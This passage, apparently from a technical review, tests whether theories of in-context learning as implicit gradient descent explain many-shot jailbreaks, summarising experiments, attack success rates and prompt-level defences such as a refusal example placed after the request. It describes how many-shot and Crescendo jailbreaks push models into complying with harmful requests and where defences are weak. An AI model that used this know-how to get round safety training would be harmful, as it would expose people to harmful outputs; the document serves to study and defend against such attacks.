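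Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, independently extended the identity to every token position, to blocks beyond the first, and to blocks that normalise their inputs. If f is the feed-forward network's full input without the context and g is its full input with it, the change is

ΔW = W (g − f) fᵀ / ‖f‖²

Dherin and colleagues' formula is the case where f = A(x) and g = A(C, x). Innocenti and Achour checked theirs only on small transformers that solve linear regression, and their blocks still have biases. Both extensions make the identity apply to more models, but neither makes the weight change any more like learning.

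### Why the identity is not yet a theory of learning

The identity holds for any context and any weights, including, as Dherin and colleagues point out, the random weights a network has before training. An untrained network that reads a page of random characters therefore undergoes an implicit weight update by the same formula, although it has learned nothing. The identity also holds if attention is replaced by a recurrent network, an older design that reads its input one step at a time. When the changed model reproduces the original's output in tests, this confirms the algebra and the numerical precision, but it isn't evidence of learning.

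The identity alone also cannot forecast what a model will do. Calculating M requires δA, and finding δA requires running the model on the context. For a context of 500 examples, that means running the model on all 500, which already reveals the output. A forecast would need a theory of how δA changes as examples accumulate.

We also can't tell from the identity where in the model any learning takes place, because infinitely many weight changes give the same output. M is the smallest one for a given block. Goldwaser and colleagues note that in principle the final layer alone could absorb the whole context, although this caused numerical problems when they tried it.

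The most important difference from fine-tuning is that M depends on the question. In the two-dimensional example, a second question might give A(x) = (1, −1) with the same context vector (2, 0). The matrix M from the first question turns (1, −1) into (0, 0) instead of (2, 6). The matrix [[2, 0], [6, 0]] works for both questions, but if a third question gives A(x) = (2, 0), it contributes (4, 12), twice as much as it should. No single matrix works for all three.

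Adding the constant vector (2, 6) would have worked for all of them, but only because the example gives every question the same context vector. In a real model, that vector also changes with the question, whereas fine-tuning makes one change to the weights and applies it to every question.

How much does a single fixed change lose? Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, tried this on the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. They collected the changes that an instruction produced on a set of sample inputs, and calculated the one vector and one matrix per layer that fitted them best. They then removed the instruction and tested the altered model:

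| Task | Original model with the instruction | Altered model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply a list of numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Translate words from French to English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Name a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Look up entries in an invented 32-entry dictionary | 100% | 91% |

On some tasks, then, the context acts almost like a single weight change shared across questions, while on others much of its effect depends on the question. The change calculated for the invented dictionary worked significantly less well when questions were worded differently from those used to calculate it. These contexts were instructions and lists of facts, so the results don't show how well a fixed change could replace hundreds of worked examples.

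### Gradient descent on what?

Dherin and colleagues also describe their updates as gradient descent. If the context arrives one token at a time, the implicitly updated weights after each token form a sequence W₀, W₁, W₂ and so on, in which each new token i adds a matrix Gᵢ. The paper shows that each addition is a step of gradient descent on a particular loss.

That sounds like strong support for the theory, but any sequence of numbers has the same property. Suppose a weight goes from 5 to 7 and then to 4. With a learning rate of 1, the first move is a gradient step on the loss −2w, because that loss has slope −2 and gradient descent moves against the slope. The second move is a gradient step on the loss 3w. A list of daily temperatures would pass the same test. The general recipe for matrices is

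Lᵢ(W) = −trace(GᵢᵀW) / h

where the trace here multiplies matching entries of the two matrices and adds up the results, and h is the learning rate. Each loss comes from the very update it is supposed to explain. It is also a linear function with no lowest point, so there is no solution for the weights to approach.

Dherin and colleagues call the gradient form "an algebraic consequence of the additive structure of the weight updates." They say the substance of their result is in what Gᵢ measures, which is how much each token changes the attention output. If a token changes nothing, its Gᵢ is zero. Gᵢ is a useful measure of a token's influence, but it doesn't establish that the influence improves the model's answers on the demonstrated task.

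For that, the updates have to lower a loss that someone could have written down in advance, such as the squared error on the examples. Dherin and colleagues prove that this can happen with linear attention. The two examples from the start of this discussion, (1, 2) and (2, 4), show how. Replace the feed-forward network with a single row of weights, W = (w, −1), where w starts at 0. Let each token serve as its own value, let −0.1x be its key, and let the new input again be (3, 0):

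- Without the context, A(x) = (3, 0), and the prediction is 0.
- The match scores are −0.3 and −0.6, so the context adds δA = −0.3 × (1, 2) − 0.6 × (2, 4) = (−1.5, −3).
- Then W δA = 3, and the formula gives M = 3 × (3, 0) / 9 = (1, 0).

Adding M changes W from (0, −1) to (1, −1), so the weight w goes from 0 to 1, the same change as in the first step of gradient descent. In this example, the general identity and the linear construction describe the same update.

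If the sign of the keys is reversed, making them +0.1x, the same calculation gives M = (−1, 0), and w goes from 0 to −1. The loss on the two examples rises from 5 to 11.25, so reading them has made the model worse at the task they demonstrate. Yet the identity still holds exactly, and the update still counts as gradient descent on some linear loss. Whether a model learns from its context therefore depends on weights that the identity does not constrain.

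### How far the proofs reach

Dherin and colleagues consider an exact link between their updates and the squared-error loss unattainable for general non-linear networks, and their evidence for these networks is experimental. In a transformer trained on linear regression, the implicit updates pointed in much the same direction as those of ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples.

Other researchers have proved that attention can perform gradient descent without the restriction to linear attention, again by choosing the weights. The linear construction compares an example with the new input by multiplying them, xᵢ·x. A kernel k(xᵢ, x) is a more flexible measure of similarity, and with it a single gradient step from zero predicts

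f(x) = η Σᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x)

*Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context* (Cheng, Chen and Sra, 2023) shows that each layer takes one step of this kind if its attention scores are computed with such a kernel. This lets a transformer learn curved relationships from its examples, whereas the linear construction can learn only straight lines. If the data come from a random process with the same kernel, the predictions approach the best possible ones as layers are added.

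Softmax attention doesn't quite fit this scheme, because it divides each score by the sum of all the scores. In *Softmax ≥ Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) treat this division as a learning rate that varies with the context. When many examples lie close to the new input, the sum is large and each example moves the prediction less. On a classification task where the input vectors have equal length, one layer of softmax attention can carry out one gradient step exactly. The researchers also trained single-layer models to sort points on a sphere into classes, and found that the models used this solution.

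So the link to a real task no longer depends on linear attention, but it still depends on specially chosen weights or on small models trained on artificial data. Goldwaser and colleagues caution that a transformer does not necessarily run that learning algorithm just because an equivalent weight change exists.

Both non-linear results also start the learner from zero, which Dragutinović and colleagues interpret as having no prior knowledge of the classes. A model trained to refuse, however, is strongly biased towards one answer before the first example. The linear construction can handle this case. Suppose earlier training has left w at −2, the opposite of the rule that the two examples demonstrate. Successive layers then take w to 0, 1 and 1.5, compared with 1, 1.5 and 1.75 for a learner that starts from 0. In this tiny model, the earlier training adds exactly one step, and the remaining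 error still halves at every step.

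## Do trained language models learn from context as gradient descent would?

A network with suitable weights can carry out gradient descent on the examples in its context, but training a language model to predict ordinary text is not guaranteed to produce such weights. To test whether it does, researchers give a model the same examples once in its context and once as training data, and compare the effects.

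### The early dispute

Dai and colleagues compared in-context learning with fine-tuning in 2022, using two GPT-style models, of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six text-classification tasks. They put up to 32 examples in the context, then fine-tuned on the same examples in the same order, once each, changing only the matrices that produce attention's keys and values. In-context learning corrected 86% of the original model's mistakes that fine-tuning corrected on the smaller model, and 89% on the larger.

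That overlap is weak evidence that the two methods work alike. In-context learning was right on about 76% of all questions, so it would probably have shared many of fine-tuning's corrections even if the two methods had nothing in common. In-context learning also helped far more than fine-tuning. On one set of film reviews, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 70.5% to 92.7% with examples in the context, but only to 73.9% with fine-tuning.

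Dai and colleagues also compared how the context and fine-tuning changed the attention output at each layer. They measured the cosine similarity of the two changes, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It averaged 0.19 on the smaller model and 0.23 on the larger, compared with about 0 for random changes.

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found that this measure can make unrelated changes look similar, because Dai and colleagues rescaled every attention output to length 1 before subtracting. Suppose the original output z has length 1, and two unrelated changes of length √3 each turn it into a vector of length 2. Rescaling halves both vectors, so each contains only half of z. Subtracting z then leaves −z/2 in both, which gives the two changes a similarity of 0.25. Without the rescaling,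 the average similarity on the smaller model fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

Deutch and colleagues then ran the test on a network with random weights, which cannot learn from its context. On the five tasks they report, its attention outputs scored an average of 0.09, the same as the trained model's. The trained model scored higher on a second measure, which compares changes in the attention weights (0.22 to 0.15), but most of that gap came from one task.

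Deutch and colleagues also pointed out that when a model reads a context, each layer's output depends only on the layers below it, whereas in ordinary training a layer's gradient comes back from the final answer through all the layers above. They tried a form of training without this feedback, in which each layer predicts the next token itself and learns only from that prediction. The similarity of the attention outputs rose from 0.10 to 0.17, and that of the changes in attention weights from 0.27 to 0.34. Both scores are still low, and they acknowledge that the improvement may have an unrelated cause.

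Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, compared the outputs of in-context learning and fine-tuning. They gave LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, up to eight examples from four classification tasks and looked at its ten most probable next tokens. Reordering the examples in the context changed this list less than replacing the context with fine-tuning did. This was also true when they fine-tuned only the value matrix of a single layer, where one of the theoretical constructions places the learning.

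However, their fine-tuning made 200 passes over at most eight examples, and they note that training on so few tends to overfit. Accuracy on a news-classification task was 42% after fine-tuning on eight examples and 69% after fine-tuning on 512. The mismatch is evidence against in-context learning working like this kind of fine-tuning, but it doesn't rule out a resemblance to other weight changes that training could produce.

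Shen and colleagues also objected that the theoretical constructions need key and query matrices whose entries are over 99.99% zeros, while LLaMA's have far fewer zeros. This objection is weaker, because rotating the space in which a network stores its vectors can fill in the zeros without changing its output.

### Does the order of the examples matter?

Gradient descent on a whole batch adds up the contributions of all the examples, so their order has no effect. If in-context learning were equivalent to it, shuffling the examples in the context would not change the model's output. Shen and colleagues put eight news examples into LLaMA-7B's context in ten different orders and found that the output probabilities varied, which rules out an exact match with batch gradient descent.

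Training on one example at a time is different. Take a model with a single weight w that predicts w·x, starting at w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.5, and two conflicting examples, (1, 2) and (1, 0):

| Method | Final weight |
|---|---|
| One step on both examples together | 0.5 |
| (1, 2) first, then (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) first, then (1, 2) | 1 |

The later example counts for more because the second step partly undoes the first. Order effects alone therefore can't rule out that in-context learning works like sequential training, which Dai and colleagues used. Shen and colleagues tested two sequential methods and found that in-context learning was still considerably more sensitive to order. The difference is one of degree and depends on the learning rate, because smaller steps make order matter less in sequential training.

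The order of examples also affects accuracy in newer models. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested open models of up to 27 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano, with 8 to 28 examples per context. Reordering the same examples typically changed accuracy by 2.0 percentage points (one standard deviation), while replacing them with other examples changed it by 2.3. On GPT-5 Nano, reordering had the larger effect.

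Whether longer contexts reduce sensitivity to example order depends on the task. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared five random orders of up to 128 examples. On classification tasks, accuracy varied little between orders. On reasoning tasks, where each example included a worked solution, the variation grew as they added examples. They take this as a sign that the model learns from a sequence of solutions much as a student learns from a course. Interference between conflicting solution methods could also explain the result.

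More examples did not always help, either. Classification accuracy rose steadily, but Llama 3.3 70B sometimes did worse on mathematics with more worked solutions. Qwen3-14B, which writes out its reasoning before answering, improved on geometry from 66.2% with 16 examples to 73.1% with 128.

### Direction and loss

Learning from context matched fine-tuning most closely in a transformer that Dherin and colleagues trained on linear regression. The implicit updates from context pointed in much the same direction as the fine-tuning updates, and test error fell in a very similar way under both methods as the number of examples grew.

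Each additional example changed the implicit update by less, with the changes approaching zero. With a recurrent network in place of attention, the updates never settled. But shrinking changes are not specific to gradient descent. Standard attention averages over its input, and adding one more item to n similar items moves their average by only about 1/n. The agreement in direction is stronger evidence, but this model had been trained on the same family of problems used to test it. Shen and colleagues had already objected to earlier experiments for this reason, since language models get no such training.

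A language model's context can also include scores. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, compare this case with reinforcement learning. In REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, a model samples N answers yᵢ to a question x, and each receives a score rᵢ. The weights θ then change by

Δθ = (η/N) Σᵢ (rᵢ − b) ∇ log P(yᵢ | x)

where η is the learning rate and b is usually the average score. Answers that score above average become more likely, and the others less likely.

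Kaneko and Baldwin construct an attention layer that uses each answer's score rᵢ as the attention weight and its vector yᵢ as the value. The layer adds (η/N) Σᵢ rᵢyᵢ to the model's current activation, which moves it towards the high-scoring answers. This update matches REINFORCE exactly only if the average score is subtracted from each score and the output layer has a particularly simple form. They do not claim that real models contain this layer.

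They gave each of five open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, eight of its own earlier outputs with scores. Higher-scoring outputs tended to gain more probability. On tasks based on reading comprehension and school mathematics, the rank correlation between score and gain in probability ranged from 0.49 to 0.74. When they shuffled the scores among the outputs, the correlation fell to within 0.03 of zero, so the effect depended on the scores shown and not just on the quality of the outputs.

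They then took one actual REINFORCE step on the same eight outputs and compared how the two methods changed the outputs' probabilities. The cosine similarity was above 0.45 for every model and task, which is clearly positive, but 0.45 still corresponds to an angle of 63 degrees. The prompt also asked for an output with a higher score, so the models may have been following that instruction. Ordinary examples, including those in a many-shot jailbreak, don't come with scores or such a request.

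### What models learn from the same data

If reading and training were the same process, a model should also generalise the same way from both. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested this on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash with invented facts. One dataset gave the names of fictional celebrities, each followed by a description. The test gave the description and asked the model to choose the name. With the whole dataset in its context, the model was almost always right. After fine-tuning on the same dataset, its accuracy was close to zero, because it always preferred names that had appeared as answers in training.

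Context had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning on other data, including comparisons between things with nonsense names. On a larger set of linked facts about categories and their properties, fine-tuning produced some correct reversals, perhaps because other facts in the set supported the same conclusion. Neither method did well on categories that had only one fact in the data.

In-context learning does better on these tests, but fine-tuning does better on some others. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) taught 18 open models artificial languages, each defined by a set of grammar rules, and measured how well the models could tell valid strings from strings with one error. With equal numbers of examples, most models did better with fine-tuning, and the gap widened as examples were added. The two methods did equally well on related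 languages with altered rules.

Two of their findings matter for long contexts. The first is that repeating the strings in the context made in-context learning worse, whereas fine-tuning benefits from several passes over the same strings because each pass takes more gradient steps that reduce the loss. Adding text to the context is therefore not equivalent to adding training steps.

Second, the two methods tended to become less alike as the number of examples grew. Ghosh and colleagues compared which test strings were easy or hard for each method. The correlation was positive but below 0.8, and it usually fell with more examples. If the same holds for other tasks, the comparison with fine-tuning is least reliable with many examples, which is where many-shot jailbreaks work. However, the models had at most 13 billion parameters and no instruction training, and the strings had no meaning.

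The differences also appear inside the models. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025), in *IA2*, compared activations in small Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models after in-context learning and after fine-tuning on the same examples, and found that the two sets of activations were not well aligned, especially in the middle layers. Part of this mismatch may come from prompt length rather than learning. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) used random text as a control in 12 models and found that most of the change in activations came from the length of the prompt, and only the remainder was related to the task. Fine-tuning doesn't make the prompt longer, so it would not reproduce the change caused by length.

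Mishra and colleagues then trained the weights to reproduce the activations from the context. With four examples of film-review sentiment, Qwen3-4B scored 85.4% with the examples in context and 65.2% after ordinary fine-tuning on them. After training on the activations alone, it scored 82.7% without a context, and adding ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 90.4%. So a fixed weight change can capture much of a context's effect, but ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples may not produce that change.

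### One weight change for every question

Unlike the update from fine-tuning, the implicit update changes with the question. Mazzawi and colleagues replaced it with a single patch for all questions, which worked almost as well as the context on some tasks and much worse on others.

One success was a patch, calculated from only ten comments, that replaced an instruction to rewrite toxic comments politely. The share of rewritten comments that were toxic was 6.7% with the instruction and 6.2% with the patch alone. The patched model's versions were somewhat less similar in meaning to human-written ones, scoring 62 on a similarity measure, compared with 68 with the instruction.

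Facts were harder to transfer. The patches for invented dictionaries were less accurate on questions worded differently from those used to calculate them, and the gap grew with the size of the dictionary:

| Entries in the dictionary | Accuracy with the same wordings | Accuracy with new wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 83.3% |
| 8 | 99% | 79.1% |
| 16 | 98% | 53.0% |
| 32 | 91% | 42.7% |

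The patches had partly fitted the wording rather than the facts. Calculating them from more varied questions might help. In a one-layer transformer trained on regression, Dherin and colleagues found that the gap between familiar and new questions narrowed as they used more questions, up to 100.

Complying with harmful requests is arguably more like rewriting comments than looking up entries, since one general behaviour applies to many inputs. If so, a shared update is more plausible for jailbreaks than the dictionary results suggest. But none of these patches came from worked examples, and the answer may depend on the type of context. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) found that as the context grew, successive activations in Gemma 2 models followed straighter paths for natural language and structured grids, but not consistently for sets of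 worked examples.

### Which properties carry over to jailbreaks?

On linear regression, context and training push a model in nearly the same **direction**. In language models, the agreement ranges from moderate to no better than in an untrained network, depending on the measure. It is reasonable to expect that examples of compliance in the context will push a model towards compliance, as fine-tuning on them would, but not that they will cause the same changes inside it.

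For many tasks, the effects of examples in the context accumulate as they would under gradient descent, usually with each example adding less than the last. Accumulation fails for repeated examples and for some reasoning tasks. The number of examples therefore can't simply be treated as a number of training steps, and a learning rate measured in fine-tuning would not give the exponent of a many-shot jailbreak.

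**Dependence on the loss** has support in a loose sense, since changing the labels or scores in a context can change which answers become more likely. But no experiment here shows a language model lowering a particular loss that researchers specified in advance, as the small regression models do. So for jailbreaks, we can be more confident in the theory's prediction of which answer should become more likely than in its prediction of how much.

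**Indifference to order** does not hold for trained language models. A forecast based only on the number of harmful examples can at best describe an average over many orders, and a model's behavior in a particular context may differ from that average.

A single shared update is at best an approximation of a context's effect on a model, and its accuracy varies with the task. The theory does not guarantee that if a context makes a model comply with one harmful request, it will work equally well on another.

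## Does the weight-update theory explain many-shot jailbreaks?

If reading a context is like a temporary weight update, reading hundreds of harmful answers should be like a short round of training on them. In May 2026, Chen and colleagues gave the fullest version of this argument so far. They also derived a defence from it, so we can test the theory against a new prediction as well as known results.

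### The case for temporary harmful training

Chen and colleagues put 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples before a fixed harmful request and recorded the activation at the request's last token in two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They plotted the results along the two directions in which activations varied most across a balanced set of harmful and harmless prompts with no examples before them. Harmful and harmless prompts occupy different regions of this plot.

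With one example in the context, the request's activations clustered in the harmful region, and the models refused. With 16 examples, the activations formed a separate cluster on the harmless side. The clusters for 2, 4 and 8 examples lay between these two, in that order.

To explain this drift, Chen and colleagues compare it with real fine-tuning. Training on N harmful question-and-answer pairs would change a model's weights from θ to

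θ − α Σᵢ ∇Lᵢ

Here α is the learning rate, Lᵢ is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the harmful answer in pair i, and the gradient ∇Lᵢ measures how strongly each weight affects that loss. They argue that reading these pairs moves the request's activation in the same direction as this training would. Each additional example moves it further, so longer contexts should make the jailbreak more effective.

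The theory also suggests a remedy. If a harmful example acts as a training step towards compliance, an example of a refusal should act as a step back. Chen and colleagues therefore add one question-and-answer pair to the input, directly after the user's request. The question is about evading security checks, and the answer is a short refusal. They use the same pair for every attack and every model. On HarmBench, many-shot attacks succeeded at these rates:

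| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 39.5% |
| Ten refusal examples in the prompt | 55.0% | 34.0% |
| Extra safety training (the better of two methods) | 25.0% | 14.5% |
| One refusal example after the request | 4.2% | 3.5% |

The added pair did little damage to ordinary use. Llama's score on GSM8K math problems fell from 78.1% to 77.8%, and its refusal rate on harmless requests that look alarming rose from 9.0% to 9.2%. The better of the two training methods raised that refusal rate to 28.0%.

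The refusal pair comes from *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), in which an overlapping group of researchers used it to repair models that had actually been trained on harmful data. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmful pairs raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 1.5% to 95.5%. Ten passes of training on the single refusal then lowered that share to 0.0%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose from 12.1% to 98.8% and then fell to 10.0%. The same short refusal also reverses the effect of a many-shot context in both models, which is the best evidence that harmful fine-tuning and many-shot contexts have something in common.

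### Do the measurements fit together?

Chen and colleagues say that the undefended rates of 63.5% for Llama and 39.5% for Qwen come from contexts with 32 examples. But in their separate test with 32 to 256 examples, Llama peaked at 63.5% with 64 examples, and Qwen rose steadily from 22.0% with 32 examples to 39.5% with 256. The main results may therefore be each model's peak. The defence looks strong either way, because the defended rates stayed at or below about 4.2% for Llama and 3.5% for Qwen at every length.

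The discrepancy matters more for the theory, under which each example should add to the push. If the attack on Llama peaked at 64 examples, adding another 192 did not strengthen it.

Chen and colleagues also measured the drift with up to 16 examples but the success rates with 32 or more, so they don't show that a larger drift goes with more harmful answers. By 16 examples, the request's activations had reached the harmless side of the plot, yet with 32 examples Qwen still gave safe answers to 78% of requests, taking the lower figure. Crossing to the harmless side therefore does not seem enough to make a model comply, although the request in the plot may have been an unusually easy one.

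Some of the drift may be unrelated to the harmful content of the examples. Longer prompts change a model's activations whatever they contain, and the experiment had no control with harmless examples of the same length. Every question also opened with the same words, and every answer was a bulleted list, so the models may partly have been picking up a format.

### What the derivation assumes

The theory's main formula describes the activation Z(x) of a request x after one training step on N examples. To a first approximation, the step changes the activation by

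ΔZ(x) ≈ −(η/N) Σᵢ ∇Z(x)·∇Lᵢ

where η is a learning rate and ∇Z(x) describes how each weight affects the request's activation. The product ∇Z(x)·∇Lᵢ therefore gives the effect on this request of training on example i.

The formula describes a model whose weights have actually changed and which reads the request without any examples. It does not describe what attention does with a context, so it does not prove, as Chen and colleagues claim, that reading N examples moves an activation as training would.

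*COLD-Steer* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026) uses the weight-update theory to steer models. It calculates the gradients for a set of examples, estimates how a training step would change a new prompt's activation, and adds that change directly. This achieved up to 95% steering effectiveness with 50 times fewer examples than the best alternative. The results are good evidence that a simulated training step can control a model's behaviour, but not that a model simulates such a step when it reads a prompt.

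The link between reading and training therefore depends on the identity from Dherin and colleagues. That identity holds for any context and any weights, so it can't show that harmful examples produce the same weight change as training on them would.

A direct test would be to fine-tune each model on the same harmful examples and compare how far and in which direction the same request's activation moves. Chen and colleagues do not report such a test in the main text or appendix. They acknowledge that their account is an approximation that leaves out some details of the architecture and of each model's safety training.

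Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the same two models, which allows an indirect comparison. Training on 100 harmful examples made both models answer more than 95% of harmful requests. On the two sets of requests that Chen and colleagues used, the many-shot attacks without defenses succeeded at most 74.8% of the time on Llama and 43.5% on Qwen. The two studies used different test requests and judges, so the exact gaps mean little. The theory could also explain the weaker effect of context by assuming a lower learning rate for reading than for training. But Qwen was slightly more vulnerable than Llama to the training and much less vulnerable to the context, so each model would need its own rate, which the theory does not predict.

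### Sum or average?

The formula for fine-tuning adds up the gradients, while the formula for activations divides their sum by N, which removes the effect the theory is supposed to explain.

Suppose every harmful example has roughly the same effect g on the request's activation. Summing the effects of N examples gives a total shift of −αNg, which grows with each example. Averaging them gives −ηg, whether there is one example or 256. With an average, adding examples would only make the shift less variable, so the clusters in the plot would become tighter without moving towards the harmless side. The drift that Chen and colleagues observed requires something closer to a sum, at least up to 16 examples.

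Replacing the average with a sum would make the training step grow with the number of examples. The formula is accurate only for small steps, so it would be least reliable for long contexts. Alternatively, η could increase with N, but the theory would then need a rule for how fast it increases. That rule would determine how the attack scales, and the gradients alone don't supply it.

Experiments that mix harmful and harmless examples can help show whether the weight updates from each example are summed or averaged. A model already answers harmless questions, so training it on another such answer should change it very little. Adding harmless examples should therefore make almost no difference to an attack if the updates are summed, but if they are averaged, the added examples increase N and so weaken the effect of each harmful one.

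Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, ran this kind of experiment on four open models. They fixed the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32, placed varying numbers of harmless ones before them, and measured how often the model complied with a final harmful request:

| Model | Effect of adding harmless examples | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
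| Llama-3.1-8B | Less compliance | An average |
| Gemma-4-31B | Less compliance | An average |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | No clear effect | A sum |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Slightly more compliance | Neither |

According to the curve that Dai and Patel fitted, 31 harmless examples would cut the odds of compliance roughly in half on both Llama and Gemma. They suggest a different explanation, that ordinary helpful conversations reinforce a model's role as a harmless assistant. If so, the harmless examples have their own effect, and the weakening is not evidence for averaging. Either way, no single version of the formula fits all four models.

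### Can one refusal outweigh 256 harmful examples?

In both a sum and an average, N harmful examples contribute N terms and the added refusal contributes one. To cancel the harmful examples completely, the refusal would need 32 times the effect of a typical harmful example when there are 32 of them, and 256 times when there are 256. Yet the defence worked about equally well across that range.

Chen and colleagues explain this by noting that safety training teaches a model to answer many different harmful requests with a few similar refusals. They argue that a refusal example therefore produces a large, concentrated gradient, while harmful examples produce weaker, more scattered ones. They did not measure the size of these gradients.

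Zhang and colleagues found that the gradient from a single refusal points in much the same directions as the average gradient over many refusals, with an overlap of 0.88 on Llama-3.1-8B, where 1 would be a perfect match. This similarity in direction helps to explain how one refusal can stand in for many, but not how it can outweigh hundreds of harmful answers.

Their repair of fine-tuned models also differs from the defence in two ways:

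- The harmful training was over before the repair began, so the harmful examples no longer pulled in the other direction. In a many-shot jailbreak, they are all still in the context when the model writes its answer.
- The repair took ten passes over the refusal, and each pass corrected the error that remained after the last one. In the context, the model reads the refusal once.

The gradient-descent theory of in-context learning can suggest that one safety judgement is not enough to make a model refuse. In *RAPO*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the theory to models that reason in writing before they answer. They start from von Oswald and colleagues' linear-attention construction and treat a jailbreak as one harmful goal mixed with k harmless concepts. In this setting, they prove that the number of safety judgements a model needs in its reasoning before it refuses grows at least in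 proportion to k.

They also examined the reasoning of Qwen3-1.7B on one set of harmful requests. Sentences about safety made up 36.8% of its reasoning when it refused and 17.6% when it complied. This is only a correlation, since a model may write more about safety because it is about to refuse. The theorem is about disguised requests rather than many-shot contexts, so it doesn't contradict the success of Chen and colleagues' defence. But one group has used the theory to argue that one safety step is enough, and another has used it to argue that many are needed. The number needed depends on how strong each step is, which both groups had to assume.

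### The order problem

Chen and colleagues also moved the refusal example around in the context. Where they put it made an enormous difference to the success of many-shot attacks on Llama:

| Position of the refusal example | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal example | 63.5% | 74.8% |
| Before the harmful examples | 58.0% | 69.0% |
| Among the harmful examples | 42.5% | 51.2% |
| After the request | 4.2% | 4.5% |

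AdvBench is another public set of harmful requests. A plain sum or average has the same value in any order, so it predicts no difference between the last three rows.

Training on one example at a time does better. The less likely the model considers an example's answer, the more that example changes the model. A refusal at the start of the context would teach the model almost nothing, because it still refuses at that point. After a long series of harmful answers, the same refusal would correct a large error. Sequential training therefore predicts the right ranking of the three positions. It is also consistent with Dai and Patel's finding that the most recent examples in mixed contexts have the most influence, although a model could favour recent text for many other reasons.

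But sequential training can't rescue the explanation that Chen and colleagues give for their defence. They write the total shift in the request's activation as the sum of two parts:

ΔZ(x) ≈ ΔZ_harm(x) + ΔZ_safe(x)

ΔZ_harm comes from the harmful examples and ΔZ_safe from the refusal. A token cannot attend to later tokens, so a refusal placed after the request cannot change the request's activations, and ΔZ_safe is then exactly zero. ΔZ_safe can be nonzero only if the refusal comes before the request, and in those positions the defence barely works or works only partly.

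The added refusal must therefore act when the model starts its answer, where attention can reach the harmful examples, the request and the refusal. Chen and colleagues could restate their theory for that position, but they measured the drift only at the end of the request and only in undefended contexts. To support the restated theory, they would need to show that activations at the start of the answer drift towards compliance as harmful examples accumulate, and that the refusal moves them back.

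The experiment also does not show whether the refusal works because it comes last or because it comes after the request. Placing the refusal between the final harmful example and the request would distinguish these explanations, but Chen and colleagues did not test that position.

### What the 2024 defences add

Older results on Claude 2.0 also suggest that position matters more than the number of refusals. Anil and colleagues tested two defences that change only the prompt. One placed 20 harmful questions with Claude's own refusals before the attack, which lowered the success rate with 205 harmful examples only from 61% to 54%. The other placed a written warning before the attack and a one-sentence reminder after the final request, which lowered the rate to 2%.

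If a single refusal had hundreds of times the effect of a harmful example, 20 refusals should have stopped the attack easily. Chen and colleagues' own results raise the same doubt, because Llama still gave harmful answers to 55.0% of requests when the prompt contained ten refusals. A theory of sequential training can explain why refusals at the start do so little, but it has more difficulty explaining the warning. The warning contains no question or answer for a model to train on, so the model has to understand it as an instruction.

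Both defences that worked put text after the request. Anil and colleagues did not test the warning and the reminder separately, so we can't tell which of them worked. Chen and colleagues did not compare their refusal with other text in the same place. If a short reminder there, or even a harmless question with its answer, worked as well as a refusal, we would not need an opposing gradient to explain the result.

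The defence also worked on attacks that contain no series of harmful examples. One of them, Crescendo, starts with harmless questions and escalates over several turns. Chen and colleagues designed the defence for many-shot attacks, but it worked even better against Crescendo, whose success rate on Llama fell from 77.0% to 0.0%. The model's own earlier answers may have acted as examples in these conversations. A simpler possibility is that a refusal just before the answer makes another refusal likely, whatever came earlier.

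### A limit from softmax attention

The choice between a sum and an average looks different if we start from the standard attention formula. The argument below is an inference from that formula, not a result from the papers above.

With softmax, an attention head's output is an average of the value vectors vᵢ, weighted by the attention weights aᵢ:

A = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

Suppose no value vector is longer than R. A weighted average can't be longer than the longest vector in it, so A has a length of at most R, with or without the context. The context vector is the difference between these two outputs:

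‖δA‖ = ‖A(C, x) − A(x)‖ ≤ ‖A(C, x)‖ + ‖A(x)‖ ≤ 2R

The context can't change one head's output by more than 2R, however many examples it contains. In Llama and Qwen, the same R holds for every possible context because these models rescale each vector to a standard size before calculating its value vector. A similar limit, with a larger constant, applies to the combined output of all the heads in a layer.

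Linear attention has no such limit, because its weights don't have to sum to 1. If each example contributes the same vector u, then n examples contribute n·u, which grows with the context. The constructions in which attention performs gradient descent mostly use linear attention, so they can suggest growth that a real model's attention can't sustain.

To see how much difference this makes, suppose n examples together receive a share n/(n + 10) of a head's attention, and the remaining text receives the rest. This has the same form as the toy model that Anil and colleagues used to explain the power law, and the 10 is arbitrary. The context vector is then this share multiplied by a fixed vector, the shift that would result if the examples received all the attention. With that full shift as the unit, we can compare softmax attention to a sum and an average in which the first example contributes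 0.1:

| Examples | Average | Softmax attention | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.4 |
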